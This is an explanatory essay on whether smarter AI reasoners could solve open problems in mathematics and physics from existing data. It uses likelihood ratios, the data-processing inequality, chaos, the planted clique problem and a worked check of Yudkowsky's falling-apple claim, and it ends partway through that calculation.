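# The limits of intelligence in mathematics and physics when data are limited

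## The claim that better reasoning runs out of data

In discussions of advanced artificial intelligence, *returns to intelligence* means how much more of a problem a reasoner solves when only its reasoning improves. Returns are high in chess, where a stronger player beats a weaker one from the same starting position, and zero in calling a fair coin toss, where intelligence does not help. Open problems in mathematics and physics mostly lie in between, and informed people disagree widely about where. Some think that many of the important ones are *data-limited problems*, whose answers cannot be settled by the available observations, however well anyone analyses them. Others think that people have so far worked out only a small part of what can be learned from their evidence and axioms.

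### Intelligence as a factor of production

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, imagined in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, running as millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. He rejected the view that such a system would transform the world within days. He also rejected the view that real-world data and social factors limit progress so much that extra intelligence would add very little, although he noted that careful writers such as Tyler Cowen and Matt Yglesias had raised this as a serious concern.

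Amodei takes his own answer from the economic idea of marginal returns. The marginal return to a factor of production, such as labour or land, is the extra output from one more unit of it while the other factors stay fixed. An air force with ten planes and ten pilots gains little from an eleventh pilot. Amodei proposed treating intelligence as one such factor and asking which others become limiting once it is plentiful. The economist Benjamin Jones later quoted the passage at the start of a paper on AI.

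Amodei listed five such factors. The first is the speed of the outside world. Cells grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Another is the need for data. Today's particle physicists are ingenious and have many theories, he wrote, but too little accelerator data to choose between them. He said it is not clear that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. The others include constraints from humans, such as the law and the rules for clinical trials, and physical laws, such as the speed of light.

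The remaining factor is intrinsic complexity, which has some simple mathematics behind it. In a chaotic system a small initial error $\delta$ grows exponentially, roughly as $\delta e^{\lambda t}$, where $\lambda$ is the rate of growth. A forecast fails once the error reaches the largest size $\Delta$ that the forecaster can tolerate, which happens at

$$t = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\Delta}{\delta}.$$

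If the error doubles every day, measuring a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by about ten days, and a million times more precisely by about twenty.

Amodei still expected intelligence to find ways around many of these limits in the long run, for instance by designing instruments to collect the missing data. In biology, he thought that more talented researchers could raise the rate of major discoveries tenfold or more. His reasons are also signs of high returns to intelligence that one can look for in other fields. A few people make such discoveries repeatedly, often on small budgets, and many of the discoveries do not depend on one another. Some could also have come much earlier, and the delay suggests that people lacked the idea. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that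 it could serve as a general tool for editing genes.

Intelligence and data can partly replace each other. A good detective, for example, needs fewer clues than a bad one. The analogy with planes and pilots rests on the unstated assumption that they can't, since a plane cannot stand in for a pilot. The real disagreement between the two camps is about how far this substitution goes.

### The case for expecting more

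Readers on LessWrong, a forum for discussing AI and reasoning, objected to Amodei's view. They asked why AI should stop near the level of the best humans, and how anyone could be confident that there is no way around a given bottleneck. Under a later post, *Dario probably doesn't believe in superintelligence*, a commenter quoted him telling the journalist Ross Douthat that chess and Go have an extremely high ceiling for intelligence while the real world "has a lot of limiters". Another commenter called this view extremely overconfident, arguing that nobody knows what a superintelligence could discover from the data we already have or the experiments we can already run.

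That reply usually comes with two arguments, both of which appear in the same thread. The first is that some people reason far better than others even though all human brains weigh about three pounds and run on about 20 watts, so the point where further improvement stops helping is probably a long way off. This is decent evidence that minds much better than ours are possible, but weaker evidence that they would do better on any particular problem, since people who differ enormously at chess are equally good at calling coin tosses. The particle physicists in Amodei's example are already among the best human reasoners, and even the best of them have not singled out a theory.

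The other argument for the claim is that the known laws of physics, which consist of two theories, would fit on a postcard. *General relativity*, which Einstein completed in 1915, describes gravity as the curving of space and time by mass and energy. Satellite navigation relies on it, because clocks in the satellites gain about 38 microseconds a day on clocks on the ground, mostly because gravity is weaker in orbit. The *Standard Model* is the accepted theory of the known particles and of all known forces except gravity. It covers both the electrons in a lamp's wire and the light the lamp gives off. The commenter asked what it means to need an experiment in principle if so few symbols cover so much. On this view, once the laws are known, experiments mainly reduce the amount of computing needed.

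But the same commenter grants that people need experiments to pin down the laws, and in particle physics the problem is that some laws are still unknown. The Standard Model also contains about nineteen numbers, including the masses of the electron and the quarks, that physicists had to measure because nobody has derived them from a deeper theory. Others in the thread pointed out that laws describe how things develop but not where they start, so a reasoner who knew every law would still have to find out what a dog is.

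The postcard does support a more modest claim, that if the true laws are short, there are fewer candidates and less evidence is needed to choose among them. But undiscovered laws may not be short. Noah Smith, in Noahpinion's *A conversation with Claude*, argues that human science consists of finding the patterns that compress into simple formulas, and that other stable patterns may be too complex for a person to hold in mind or even notice. On his account, the known laws of physics could be short partly because those are the ones people can find. He expects AI to discover some of the complex patterns, but he expects neither humans nor AI to get much beyond conjecture where data are sparse.

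Opinions vary widely. The AI researcher François Chollet thinks people with their tools are already close to the upper limit of intelligence, while the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky has claimed that a superintelligence watching a video of a falling apple would be considering general relativity by the third frame.

### Altman's question about physics

In an August 2025 interview, transcribed in The Singju Post's *Sam Altman Shows Me GPT 5… And What's Next* (2025), Cleo Abram asked Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, about an AI system given all of physics up to 1899 and nothing later. She wanted to know at what point it would come up with general relativity. Altman applied the question to the present, asking whether a superintelligence could "just think super hard about our existing data" and solve high-energy physics without a new particle accelerator. He said that nobody knows, but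 guessed that thinking harder about existing data would bring some more progress and that the big progress would also need new machines and experiments.

Abram and Altman were asking different questions, though the conversation treated them as one. Abram's question is about thinking of a theory, because the physicists of 1899 did not have general relativity as a candidate. Present-day particle physicists have many candidates, and Amodei describes their difficulty as choosing among them. A reasoner might be very good at inventing theories and still have no way to tell which one is true.

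Kenneth Chang and Katrina Miller of The New York Times make a stronger claim in *AI Has Upended Math. Is Physics Next?*, which UDN carried in November 2026. They write that neither humans nor the most advanced AI can make significant breakthroughs in physics by thinking alone, because competing theories fit the known results and only more data can distinguish them. This describes the choice between finished theories well, but it is too strong as a rule for all of physics. Much theoretical work involves finding out what an accepted theory implies, and better reasoning has recently led to large gains there. Kagan-Kans (2026), in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, describes a test that the physicist Suvrat Raju and a colleague built from unpublished research problems, each about a day's work for someone at the top of the field. Leading models solved about 60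 percent of them in preliminary results that Raju showed in September 2026. By the time the set was complete, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve nearly 90 percent. These problems needed no new measurements, so the question of whether data are too limited should be asked about particular problems rather than physics as a whole.

### How evidence settles a question

Probability theory gives a way to do that. For example, someone might come home and find a milk jug in pieces on the kitchen floor. A *hypothesis* is a claim that may be true or false, and here there are two: the cat pushed the jug, or a draught from the open window tipped it over. The *prior* is the probability of a hypothesis before one counts the evidence. Knowing the cat, the owner sets the priors at 75 percent for the cat and 25 percent for the draught, which is odds of 3 to 1.

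There are paw prints in the milk. Suppose that a guilty cat would leave prints 60 percent of the time, and that after a draught the cat would wander through the milk anyway 20 percent of the time. The *likelihood ratio* is how much more probable the observation is under one hypothesis than under the other, here 0.6 divided by 0.2, or 3. The *posterior* is the probability after one counts the evidence, and the rule for getting it is a multiplication:

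$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{likelihood ratio} \times \text{prior odds}.$$

The odds go from 3 to 1 to 9 to 1, or 90 percent for the cat.

Suppose that a neighbour had swept up the pieces and mopped the floor before the owner came home. The owner would know only that the jug had broken, not whether there had been any prints. A jug is about equally likely to break whichever way it falls, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 3 to 1. A week of hard thought about the broken jug would not change them. Particle physicists are in this position when two theories predict the same readings at every energy their accelerators can reach. Philosophers call this *underdetermination*, meaning that several theories fit all the available evidence equally well.

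The unmopped kitchen also illustrates the opposing view. The pieces of the jug lie on the side nearer the window. The owner saw this at once but drew no conclusion from it. A cleverer visitor works out that a draught coming in would have pushed the jug away from the window. The visitor estimates that pieces would land on the window side 50 percent of the time if the cat did it and 5 percent of the time if the draught did, a likelihood ratio of 10. If the two clues are independent under each hypothesis, the odds that the cat did it rise from 9:1 to 90:1, or about 99 percent, without any new observation.

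The dispute about physics is therefore over how many such likelihood ratios physicists have yet to calculate from data they already have. A useful standard is the *ideal reasoner*, an imagined reasoner with unlimited computing power that updates on evidence exactly as probability theory requires. A problem is data-limited if even the ideal reasoner could not settle it from the existing observations; otherwise, the obstacle is something other than a lack of data.

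### How a proof settles a question

Mathematicians settle theorems by proof rather than observation, much as one solves a sudoku by reasoning from its rules and printed digits. Those rules and digits are like *axioms*, statements accepted at the start without proof. A *proof* is a chain of steps, each of which follows from the axioms or from earlier steps. A *formal system* is a fixed set of axioms and rules of proof that a machine can check. Most mathematicians implicitly work in *ZFC*, the standard axioms of set theory, on which most of mathematics can be built.

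If the printer leaves out some of a sudoku's digits, the puzzle may have two correct solutions, one with a 4 in the top left corner and one with a 7. Even the most skilled solver then cannot prove from the rules and the remaining digits that the corner holds a 4, or that it doesn't. Logicians call a statement *independent* of a formal system when it can be neither proved nor disproved within that system.

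Checking a proof is usually far easier than finding one, and computers can now do the checking. *Lean* is a programming language and proof assistant used for this. Yates (2026) explains in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* that Lean tests whether each step follows from the definitions, assumptions and earlier results in the system, but experts still have to check whether the theorem in Lean is the one they meant. The proofs can be far too long for a person to read. In November 2026, an Anthropic mathematician announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that runs to 17 million lines of Lean, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

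### Four things a problem may lack

A problem may remain unsolved because we lack observations, axioms, computing time or a good idea, and better reasoning helps more with some of these than with others.

| What is missing | In the examples above | What better reasoning supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | A floor mopped before anyone looked for paw prints | None directly. It can get more out of the observations at hand and suggest which to make next |
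| Axioms | Too few printed digits in the sudoku | Candidates for new axioms and arguments for adopting them, but no proof from the old ones |
| Computing time | A sudoku so large that trying the possibilities would take centuries | Shorter methods, where they exist |
| A good idea | The direction of the draught | The idea itself |

Amodei's list covers the first row well and touches on the third, since chaotic systems are hard to compute as well as to measure. It doesn't mention axioms, which is natural in an essay mostly about medicine and economics. The list also includes delays, such as slow experiments, which affect when an answer arrives but not necessarily whether it can be found.

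The four rows are easy to confuse in practice because in each case an observer sees only that able people have tried for years and failed. By Amodei's account, biologists who thought before 2010 that gene editing needed more data would have been partly wrong. A problem can also lack two things at once, and then supplying one of them will seem to achieve nothing. The checks below take the four in turn, beginning with observations, where one can calculate an upper limit on what any reasoner could settle from a given body of data.

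## Calculating the most that a body of data can settle

### The evidence in one observation

Suppose a gambler has a coin that is either fair or biased to land heads 51 percent of the time, and wants to know which. A head is 0.51/0.50 = 1.02 times as probable with the biased coin as with the fair one, and a tail is 0.49/0.50 = 0.98 times as probable. To combine these likelihood ratios over independent tosses, one multiplies them or, more conveniently, adds their natural logarithms. Each head adds about 0.0198 to the total in favour of bias, and each tail subtracts about 0.0202.

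If the coin really is biased, the average gain per toss is

$$0.51\ln\frac{0.51}{0.50}+0.49\ln\frac{0.49}{0.50}\approx 0.0002.$$

Statisticians call this average the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*. If one hypothesis gives each possible outcome $x$ the probability $P(x)$ and its rival gives it $Q(x)$, the divergence is

$$D(P\|Q)=\sum_x P(x)\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

It is the average evidence for $P$ that one observation provides when $P$ is true. It is never negative, and it is zero only when each outcome has the same probability under both hypotheses.

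Suppose the gambler wants a likelihood ratio of 1,000, enough to raise a probability of 50 percent to 99.9 percent. The natural logarithm of 1,000 is about 6.9, and dividing that by 0.0002 gives about 35,000, the average number of tosses needed. An ideal reasoner needs as many tosses as anyone else who can count heads and tails, because those two counts contain everything in the record that bears on the question.

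For a coin that lands heads with probability $0.5+\varepsilon$, the divergence is roughly $2\varepsilon^2$, so an effect a tenth as large takes a hundred times as much data to detect. The gambler would need about 340 tosses to detect a coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time, and about 3.5 million to detect one that lands heads 50.1 percent of the time.

The likelihood ratio also varies by chance. After 35,000 tosses of the biased coin, it falls between about 25 and 45,000 in two cases out of three. The last column is based on a slightly different test, in which someone picks one of the two coins at random, tosses it, and shows the results to a reasoner who has to name the coin. The column gives the highest success rate that any method can reach.

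| Tosses | Typical likelihood ratio for the true coin | Best possible success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.02 | 54% |
| 1,000 | 1.2 | 62% |
| 10,000 | 7.4 | 84% |
| 35,000 | 1,100 | 97% |
| 100,000 | 490 million | 99.9% |

### Why analysis cannot add evidence

The coin is a case of a general theorem, the *data-processing inequality*. Let $W$ be the truth that someone wants to know, $X$ the data, and $Y$ anything worked out from the data, such as a graph, a summary or a genius's conclusions. Then

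$$I(Y;W)\le I(X;W).$$

Here $I(X;W)$ is the *mutual information* between data and truth, the average amount by which seeing $X$ reduces uncertainty about $W$. It is measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. The inequality means that no processing can make the data more informative about the truth. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) points out that this holds even if the processing involves chance. In the guessing game, the reasoner starts with one bit of uncertainty about the coin, and 1,000 tosses remove about 0.07 bits of it. That is the most any analysis of the tosses can extract, and a good one extracts all of it.

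Summarizing data can easily lose information. If the gambler's assistant divides the tosses into runs of 101 and records only which side came up more often in each run, the gambler needs about 55,000 tosses instead of 35,000. An analyst who goes back to the full record needs over a third fewer tosses, but no analysis can reduce the number further. This is one of the few problems where one can state exactly how much intelligence helps.

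The inequality requires that $Y$ come from $X$ alone. A reasoner who knows that the mint had trouble with its presses that year has more data than the tosses, and the calculation has to include that knowledge. This makes the ceiling hard to determine in research, because everything a scientist has read counts as data. A reasoner who has read the whole literature has a higher ceiling than a specialist who has read a tenth of it, even if both are studying the same experiment.

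### When the likelihood ratio is exactly one

Suppose that two workshops sell coins that land heads 51 percent of the time, but one bends its coins and the other weights them with lead. Every outcome of a toss is equally probable under both hypotheses, so each likelihood ratio is 1 and the divergence is zero, which is underdetermination expressed in numbers. No number of tosses will show which workshop made a given coin. Any preference between the hypotheses has to come from the prior, which might, for instance, favor the simpler explanation.

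But a glance at the coin's edge would settle the matter. Theories are underdetermined relative to a particular kind of observation, so it is worth asking which other kinds would distinguish between them.

In practice, near-ties are much like exact ties. Telling a fair coin from one that lands heads with probability 0.500001 takes about 3.5 trillion tosses, or some 110,000 years at one toss a second. Two physical theories whose predictions differ this little can be distinguished in principle, but nobody will do it by collecting data at that rate.

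Establishing underdetermination requires calculating that two theories make the same predictions. Experts' failure to choose between the theories is not enough, because they may not yet have worked out what each one predicts.

### How chaos shortens a forecast

In a chaotic system, measurements lose their predictive value with time. Today's air pressure helps predict tomorrow's weather but is almost useless for predicting the weather on a particular day next year. The length of a forecast grows only with the logarithm of the measurements' precision, as the earlier formula shows. If errors double every two days, the growth rate $\lambda$ is $\ln 2$ divided by 2, or about 0.35 per day, and measuring ten times more precisely extends the forecast by $\ln 10/0.35$, which is just under seven days. The next tenfold improvement adds the same number of days and is usually much harder to achieve.

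Heninger and Johnson (2023) of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, argue in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that chaos puts a low ceiling on some abilities, even for a mind with unlimited memory and computing power. They write that after about ten days, simulations of the atmosphere predict the weather less accurately than a guess based on past weather at the same place. Forecasts a few days ahead have improved at a roughly linear rate, which they guess is the result of applying exponentially more computing power to an exponentially harder problem.

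The clearest example in the investigation is a pinball machine. Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, calculates that uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits one of the round disks. Twelve bounces multiply it by $5^{12}$, or about 240 million, which turns an uncertainty the size of an atom into one the size of a disk. Because the uncertainty multiplies with each bounce, measuring the starting position a thousand times more precisely would extend the forecast by only about four bounces. Even that is impossible because Heisenberg's uncertainty principle applies at this scale. According to the AI Impacts page, fixing the ball's position more precisely makes its velocity less certain, and the forecast fails after a similar number of bounces.

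Readers accepted the arithmetic more readily than the conclusion about skill. A commenter under *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball* on LessWrong objected that Heninger had derived a limit on playing from the unpredictability of a machine with no player in it. Another, under *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, pointed out that expert players avoid the chaotic regions by keeping the ball where they can control it. Heninger had said that players improve by avoiding the chaos, but the objection still counts against Heninger and Johnson's claim that a proof of chaos is enough to show that a system offers diminishing returns to intelligence. The proof limits long forecasts of a system left to itself, not what someone can do by repeatedly nudging the system or measuring it again every hour.

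Averages can also stay predictable further ahead than individual events. We can predict that next July will be drier than January in Lisbon, even though we can't predict whether it will rain there on a given day that month. Heninger and Johnson think that a superintelligence might predict the statistics of chaotic motion better than people do and might find patterns that people have missed. In some systems even the statistics drift unpredictably, which leaves little to find. Heninger and Johnson say it is an unsolved question whether the human brain is mostly chaotic.

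### Systems that no algorithm can be sure of learning

*Adversarial dynamical systems characterize when data-driven learning succeeds or fails* (Colbrook, Mezić and Stepanenko, 2024) proves a more recent theorem, which is narrower than the University of Cambridge made it seem. Announcing the paper's publication in *Nature Communications* in 2026, the university described a much harsher limit, with problems that even the most powerful AI cannot reliably solve, however much data it gets.

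It concerns a system that moves from each state $x$ to the next by a fixed rule $F$. The learner does not know the rule but gets any number of perfect snapshots, each a state together with its successor. Its task is to find the *spectrum* of the system's *Koopman operator* $\mathcal{K}$, the operation that turns any measurement $g$ of the present state into its value one step later:

$$[\mathcal{K}g](x)=g(F(x)).$$

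The spectrum is roughly the set of rates at which patterns in the system oscillate, grow or fade. For Arctic sea ice, it includes the rates of a yearly cycle and a slow decline.

Colbrook and colleagues considered two well-studied families of rules. One consists of continuous, reversible rules on a disc that preserve area, as a frictionless system does. The other consists of smooth, reversible rules on a line segment. They showed that any procedure that refines its answer step by step as the data grow will fail to converge to the right spectrum for at least one system in each family. No procedure that makes random choices can have more than a 50 percent chance of success on every system in a family. These results hold for any kind of computer.

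One cause of the trouble is that the learner cannot tell when it has enough data. For example, the average energy of an oscillating system may converge to its true value as measurements accumulate, but the convergence can be arbitrarily slow, so a figure that has looked steady for a million steps may still be wrong.

Unlimited snapshots determine a continuous rule completely, and the rule determines its spectrum, so the data do contain the answer. The theorem rules out a single procedure that is guaranteed to compute the spectrum from snapshots for every system in the family. Colbrook and colleagues note that an algorithm can sometimes work for a single known system. They also found a procedure that always works, with error bounds, if the learner knows in advance how smooth the rule is and that it preserves area (or, more generally, volume). Without either piece of knowledge, one can still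 reach the spectrum by taking three limits in succession, first letting the number of snapshots go to infinity, then the number of quantities measured, and finally tightening the tolerance to zero. Nobody can complete the first limit in practice, but the existence of this route confirms that the data contain enough information.

The university's announcement also says that the same instability may explain why chatbots make things up. Colbrook and colleagues mention this possibility but have not proved it.

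Their paper also gives a good example of how much better analysis can help, because earlier forecasts of Arctic sea ice had not reached the ceiling. They applied their method to monthly satellite measurements of the ice from 1979 to 2021 and found a slowly fading pattern, concentrated in the Barents and Kara Seas, that earlier work with a standard method had not detected in the Arctic. They then forecast which areas would be open water up to six months ahead. At every lead time beyond one month, their forecasts were more accurate than those of both IceNet, a deep-learning system, and SEAS5, a leading physical model from the European weather centre. The new method has at most about 260,000 adjustable numbers and trains on a laptop in under a second, whereas IceNet has 44 million and takes more than a day to train on a graphics processor.

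### Chollet's claim that people are close to the bound

Chollet, who designs tests of AI capability, argued in March 2026 that people are already near the upper limit of intelligence. In tweets quoted by Noahpinion, he wrote that "Intelligence is a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound." By this he meant how well a mind converts experience into models that also work in new situations. On this view, making a mind more intelligent is more like making a ball rounder than making a tower taller, because once the ball is nearly spherical, further polishing changes little. Chollet granted that clever individuals are not quite at the bound. He also granted that machines will be faster and have unlimited working memory and perfect recall, but he thinks people can mostly get these advantages from external tools.

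That a bound exists follows from the data-processing inequality. That people are near it is an empirical claim and needs its own evidence.

Noah Smith, the economist who writes Noahpinion, suggested something similar a year earlier and takes the claim seriously. He argues that even an infinitely capable model can extract only the information that is there, and that in chaotic systems the resources needed to extract more may grow without limit. He quotes Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who think that many real tasks have a high *irreducible error*, meaning that part of the outcome is random no matter how much one knows. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections. Forecasting contests can test that prediction, but it would not apply to fields such as materials science, where outcomes are far less random.

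Smith also has a reason to think Chollet is wrong. He thinks some patterns, which he calls "cloud laws", are too complex for a person to hold in mind. In his example, language, researchers spent decades looking for the principles by which people convey meaning and made little progress. Language models now write like people, although nobody can say how they do it. If much of nature follows such laws, external tools will not make up for this human limit, because people working together have to break a pattern into pieces small enough for one person to explain to another.

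Towell also argues, in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, that a person can write down 500 variables in a notebook but can consider only about seven at once, and so can't see a pattern that appears only when all 500 are taken together. His example is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. It learned from structures that laboratories had measured over decades. Biologists had supercomputers and the same measurements but could not make such predictions.

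Towell also makes a weaker argument from the *No Free Lunch theorem*, according to which no method is best across all possible problems. It shows that "near the bound" has to mean near it for some range of problems, which Chollet could accept. It does not show that people are far from the bound in physics, because the problems in physics are not a random sample of all possible problems.

### Answers that are in the data but out of reach

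The *planted clique problem*, a puzzle from computer science, shows that data can determine much more than anyone can get out of them. In a network of a million accounts, a coin toss decides whether to link each pair. Someone then secretly picks a group and links all its members to one another. Computer scientists call a group with every possible link a *clique*, and the task is to find the hidden one.

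Small cliques also arise by chance. In a network of $n$ accounts, the expected number of accidental cliques of size $k$ is

$$\binom{n}{k}\,2^{-k(k-1)/2},$$

the number of possible groups times the probability that all the links within a group exist. With a million accounts there are about $10^{192}$ groups of 40, and the expected number of accidental cliques among them is less than $10^{-42}$. Anyone who found a clique of 40 could therefore be practically certain that it was the hidden one. An ideal reasoner would find it by checking every group.

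No computer will ever check $10^{192}$ groups. The known fast methods work only when the hidden group has roughly $\sqrt{n}$ members, here about 1,000. Counting links shows why. An ordinary account has 500,000 links, give or take about 500. Belonging to a hidden group of 1,000 adds about 500 links, as much as the usual variation, and a method that combines many accounts can detect that. Belonging to a group of 40 adds about 20, which is too few to stand out from the usual variation. For groups between these sizes, the data are enough to identify the group, but nobody has found a method that does so in a reasonable time or proved that no such method exists.

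Chollet's single bound therefore becomes two, one set by the data and another, which may be far lower, set by the reasoner's computing power. Human brains could be excellent at converting experience, given what a brain can compute, and still leave most of the evidence in a data set unused. The planted clique is an artificial puzzle, though, and does not show that physics contains a large gap between the two bounds.

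Finzi and colleagues have tried to build a theory of information for reasoners with limited computing power. They start from an odd consequence of the classical theory. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became superhuman at chess by playing against itself, given only the rules. In classical terms, it gained no information, because the rules already contained everything it learned. By the same reasoning, mathematicians would learn nothing when they prove a theorem from axioms they already accept.

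To repair this, Finzi and colleagues consider all the programs that run within a time limit $T$ and assign probabilities to the data $X$. They pick the program $P$ that minimises

$$|P|+\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\frac{1}{P(X)}\right],$$

where $|P|$ is the length of the program in bits and the other term is the average number of bits needed to spell out the data with its help. They call the length of the winning program the *epiplexity* of the data. It measures the structure that a reasoner with time $T$ can find. The other term measures what still looks random to that reasoner. With more computing time, they expect, the structure usually grows and the apparent randomness shrinks.

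Encryption is the extreme case. A good random-number generator can stretch a secret 256-bit key into a million binary digits. An ideal reasoner could try every key, so the sequence holds only 256 bits of uncertainty for it. Finzi and colleagues prove that if the generator is secure, nearly all the million digits look random to any reasoner with a practical amount of time, and it can find almost no structure in them. If modern cryptography is sound, a superintelligence would fail to find the key, as people do, even though the data determine it, so no real mind could fully close the gap between people and the ideal reasoner.

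Finzi and colleagues also trained language models to predict the behaviour of *cellular automata*, rows of black and white cells that change step by step. At each step, a simple rule sets each cell's new colour based on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. The models had to predict what a row of 64 cells would look like after 48 steps. They quickly learned a rule that produces periodic patterns. On a second rule, which produces complex but partly orderly behaviour, they kept improving as they got more computing power. They made no progress on a third, rule 30, whose output the researchers describe as inherently intractable to predict with limited computation.

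That description is too strong. Anyone who guesses rule 30 can work out the final row with 3,072 look-ups (48 times 64) in a table of eight entries, which takes a computer a fraction of a second. The models lacked the rule rather than the computing time, so their failure is weak evidence of what other kinds of learner could have found.

*Financial Epiplexity* (2026) applies the theory to markets and makes a similar distinction. A risk model can learn a great deal from the output of a program that simulates financial crises, but it may have very little left to learn once it has the program itself. Real prices may likewise come from a partly deterministic mechanism that investors have yet to discover, but simulators cannot show how much of the uncertainty in real markets comes from not knowing such a mechanism.

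### How far people are from the ceiling

The ceiling works best for showing that the data cannot settle a question. One multiplies the average evidence per observation by the number of observations and compares the result with the logarithm of the likelihood ratio required. If it falls far short, the problem is data-limited. Thinking longer about the coin will not help a gambler who will only ever have 1,000 tosses. If there is more than enough evidence, the answer may still require too much computation, or nobody may have had the right idea.

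To say how close people are to the ceiling, one also needs to know how much of the evidence they have already used. For the coin this is easy, since anyone who has counted the heads has used all of it. It is much harder in research, because calculating the divergence requires knowing how probable the data are under each theory, and working that out is often most of the job. Researchers can instead reanalyse old data with a new method and see whether they learn anything more, as Colbrook and colleagues did with sea ice and as physicists do with old collider and sky-survey data. If they do, the earlier analysis fell short of the ceiling, but finding nothing more doesn't show that it reached the ceiling, since the new method may be no better.

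The calculation also covers only the hypotheses someone has thought to compare. Suppose the coin is fair overall but, because of how the gambler flips it, each toss differs from the one before 60 percent of the time. About 340 tosses are enough to establish this with a likelihood ratio of 1,000. Statisticians who only count heads could go through 35,000 tosses, all correctly conclude that the coin is not biased, and all miss the pattern, even though the record holds about 100 times the evidence needed to establish it.

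## Worked case: general relativity from a video of a falling apple

Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark about a falling apple is the best-known claim that people leave most of their evidence unused, and it is specific enough to check with arithmetic.

### What Yudkowsky wrote

The remark comes from *That Alien Message*, a May 2008 short story on the website Read the Sequences. In the story, people with an average IQ of 140 see stars brighten or dim, one each second, and work out that the changes encode a binary message. Over a month and a half they receive about four million bits, which form a grid somewhat like a picture. They study it for ten years before a second grid arrives, and then a third. From a handful of grids they work out much of the physics of the senders' world, which has five dimensions of space. The people represent an AI, and the slow-witted senders represent us.

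Yudkowsky then writes that, in our own world, a "Bayesian superintelligence" (something close to the ideal reasoner) with a webcam would invent general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple. He says the theory might rank below Newtonian mechanics but would still be "a hypothesis under direct consideration", and that the superintelligence might even guess it from the first frame if that frame showed a bent blade of grass.

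His supporters often defend a weaker claim. When LessWrong reran the story in 2012, the summary in *SEQ RERUN That Alien Message* credited a huge team of experts only with deducing "principles on the order of Galilean gravity" from a frame or two, meaning that things fall with constant acceleration. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares also make a weaker claim in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, on the website of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They say the need for data may slow an AI down, but probably much less than people expect.

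Yudkowsky accepts that there is a limit to what can be inferred from data. He writes that a new bit can't be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability, and that it carries no information about anything it is uncorrelated with. He complains that people hear "there is a limit" and assume the limit must be close.

The story in *That Alien Message* is weak evidence that the limit is far away, since Yudkowsky invented a message that can be decoded. A commenter under the original post pointed out that the scientists can compare the grids with their own world, while a new AI would have no such world to draw on. Even in the story, the scientists still have two rival theories after ten years of work on the first grid. The first 128 bits of the second grid decide between them, and the third grid forces a major revision of the theory that was left.

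### What three frames of falling show

Suppose that a camera takes 30 frames a second and the apple leaves the branch at the first one. Three frames span two intervals, or 1/15 of a second, in which the apple falls

$$\tfrac12 g t^2=\tfrac12\times 9.8\times\left(\tfrac{1}{15}\right)^2\approx 0.022\ \text{metres},$$

about 2 centimetres. If each pixel covers a millimetre, the apple is about 5 pixels lower in the second frame and 22 pixels lower in the third. A reasoner who doesn't know that the apple started from rest can't yet tell whether its acceleration is constant, because some constant acceleration will fit any three positions. Only a fourth frame could contradict it.

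In 2023 a computational physicist who writes as titotal examined the claim step by step. He took it to mean that the superintelligence would give general relativity a fairly high probability, but acknowledged that other readings are possible. His reading is stronger than what Yudkowsky wrote.

He grants that a reasoner could learn a great deal from a few pictures. If the apple turns slightly as it falls, the marks near its centre shift more than those near its edge, and some disappear on one side while new ones appear on the other. A reasoner could infer from this that the red patch is a solid, three-dimensional object. A few more frames would make constant acceleration very probable. After that, new frames quickly become less informative, and the twenty-first adds little to the first twenty.

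The frames do not show why the apple accelerates. The ground might pull on everything with a constant force, objects might have some hidden property like electric charge, or the camera might be on a spaceship that is speeding up. Newton's explanation is that masses attract each other. For this to explain the fall, titotal points out, there must be something off screen about $10^{25}$ times as massive as anything in view, with its centre millions of times farther away. Ockham's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, counts against this assumption.

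A video of two apples falling side by side would make Newton's theory look worse, because the apples don't visibly move towards each other. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of about $2.7\times10^{-12}$ newtons. The acceleration titotal gives is ten times too small, but at the correct value each apple still moves only about a nanometre in ten seconds. By his estimate, a gentle breeze pushes on an apple several billion times harder than the other apple's gravity does.

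The frames also don't show how gravity changes with distance. Over a fall of 2 centimetres, an inverse-square law changes the acceleration by about 7 parts in a billion and an inverse-cube law by about 10. One could still favour the inverse square because an influence that spreads evenly through three-dimensional space weakens with the square of the distance, but this preference comes from the prior.

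### The size of the relativistic correction

General relativity predicts a slightly stronger pull at the Earth's surface than Newton's formula does. The difference, as a fraction of the whole, is about

$$\frac{GM}{rc^2}\approx 7\times10^{-10},$$

where $G$ is the gravitational constant, $M$ and $r$ are the Earth's mass and radius, and $c$ is the speed of light. Seven parts in 10 billion of a 2-centimetre fall is about $1.5\times10^{-11}$ metres, or a seventh of the width of a hydrogen atom.

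If the reasoner can locate the apple to a tenth of a pixel, detecting this would take more than ten million billion videos. When two theories' predictions for a measurement differ by $\delta$, and the measurement has random errors of typical size $\sigma$, it provides evidence of $\delta^2/2\sigma^2$ on average. Each three-frame video would give the acceleration to within about 2 percent, and so provide evidence of roughly $5\times10^{-16}$. A likelihood ratio of 1,000 requires total evidence of $\ln 1000 \approx 6.9$.

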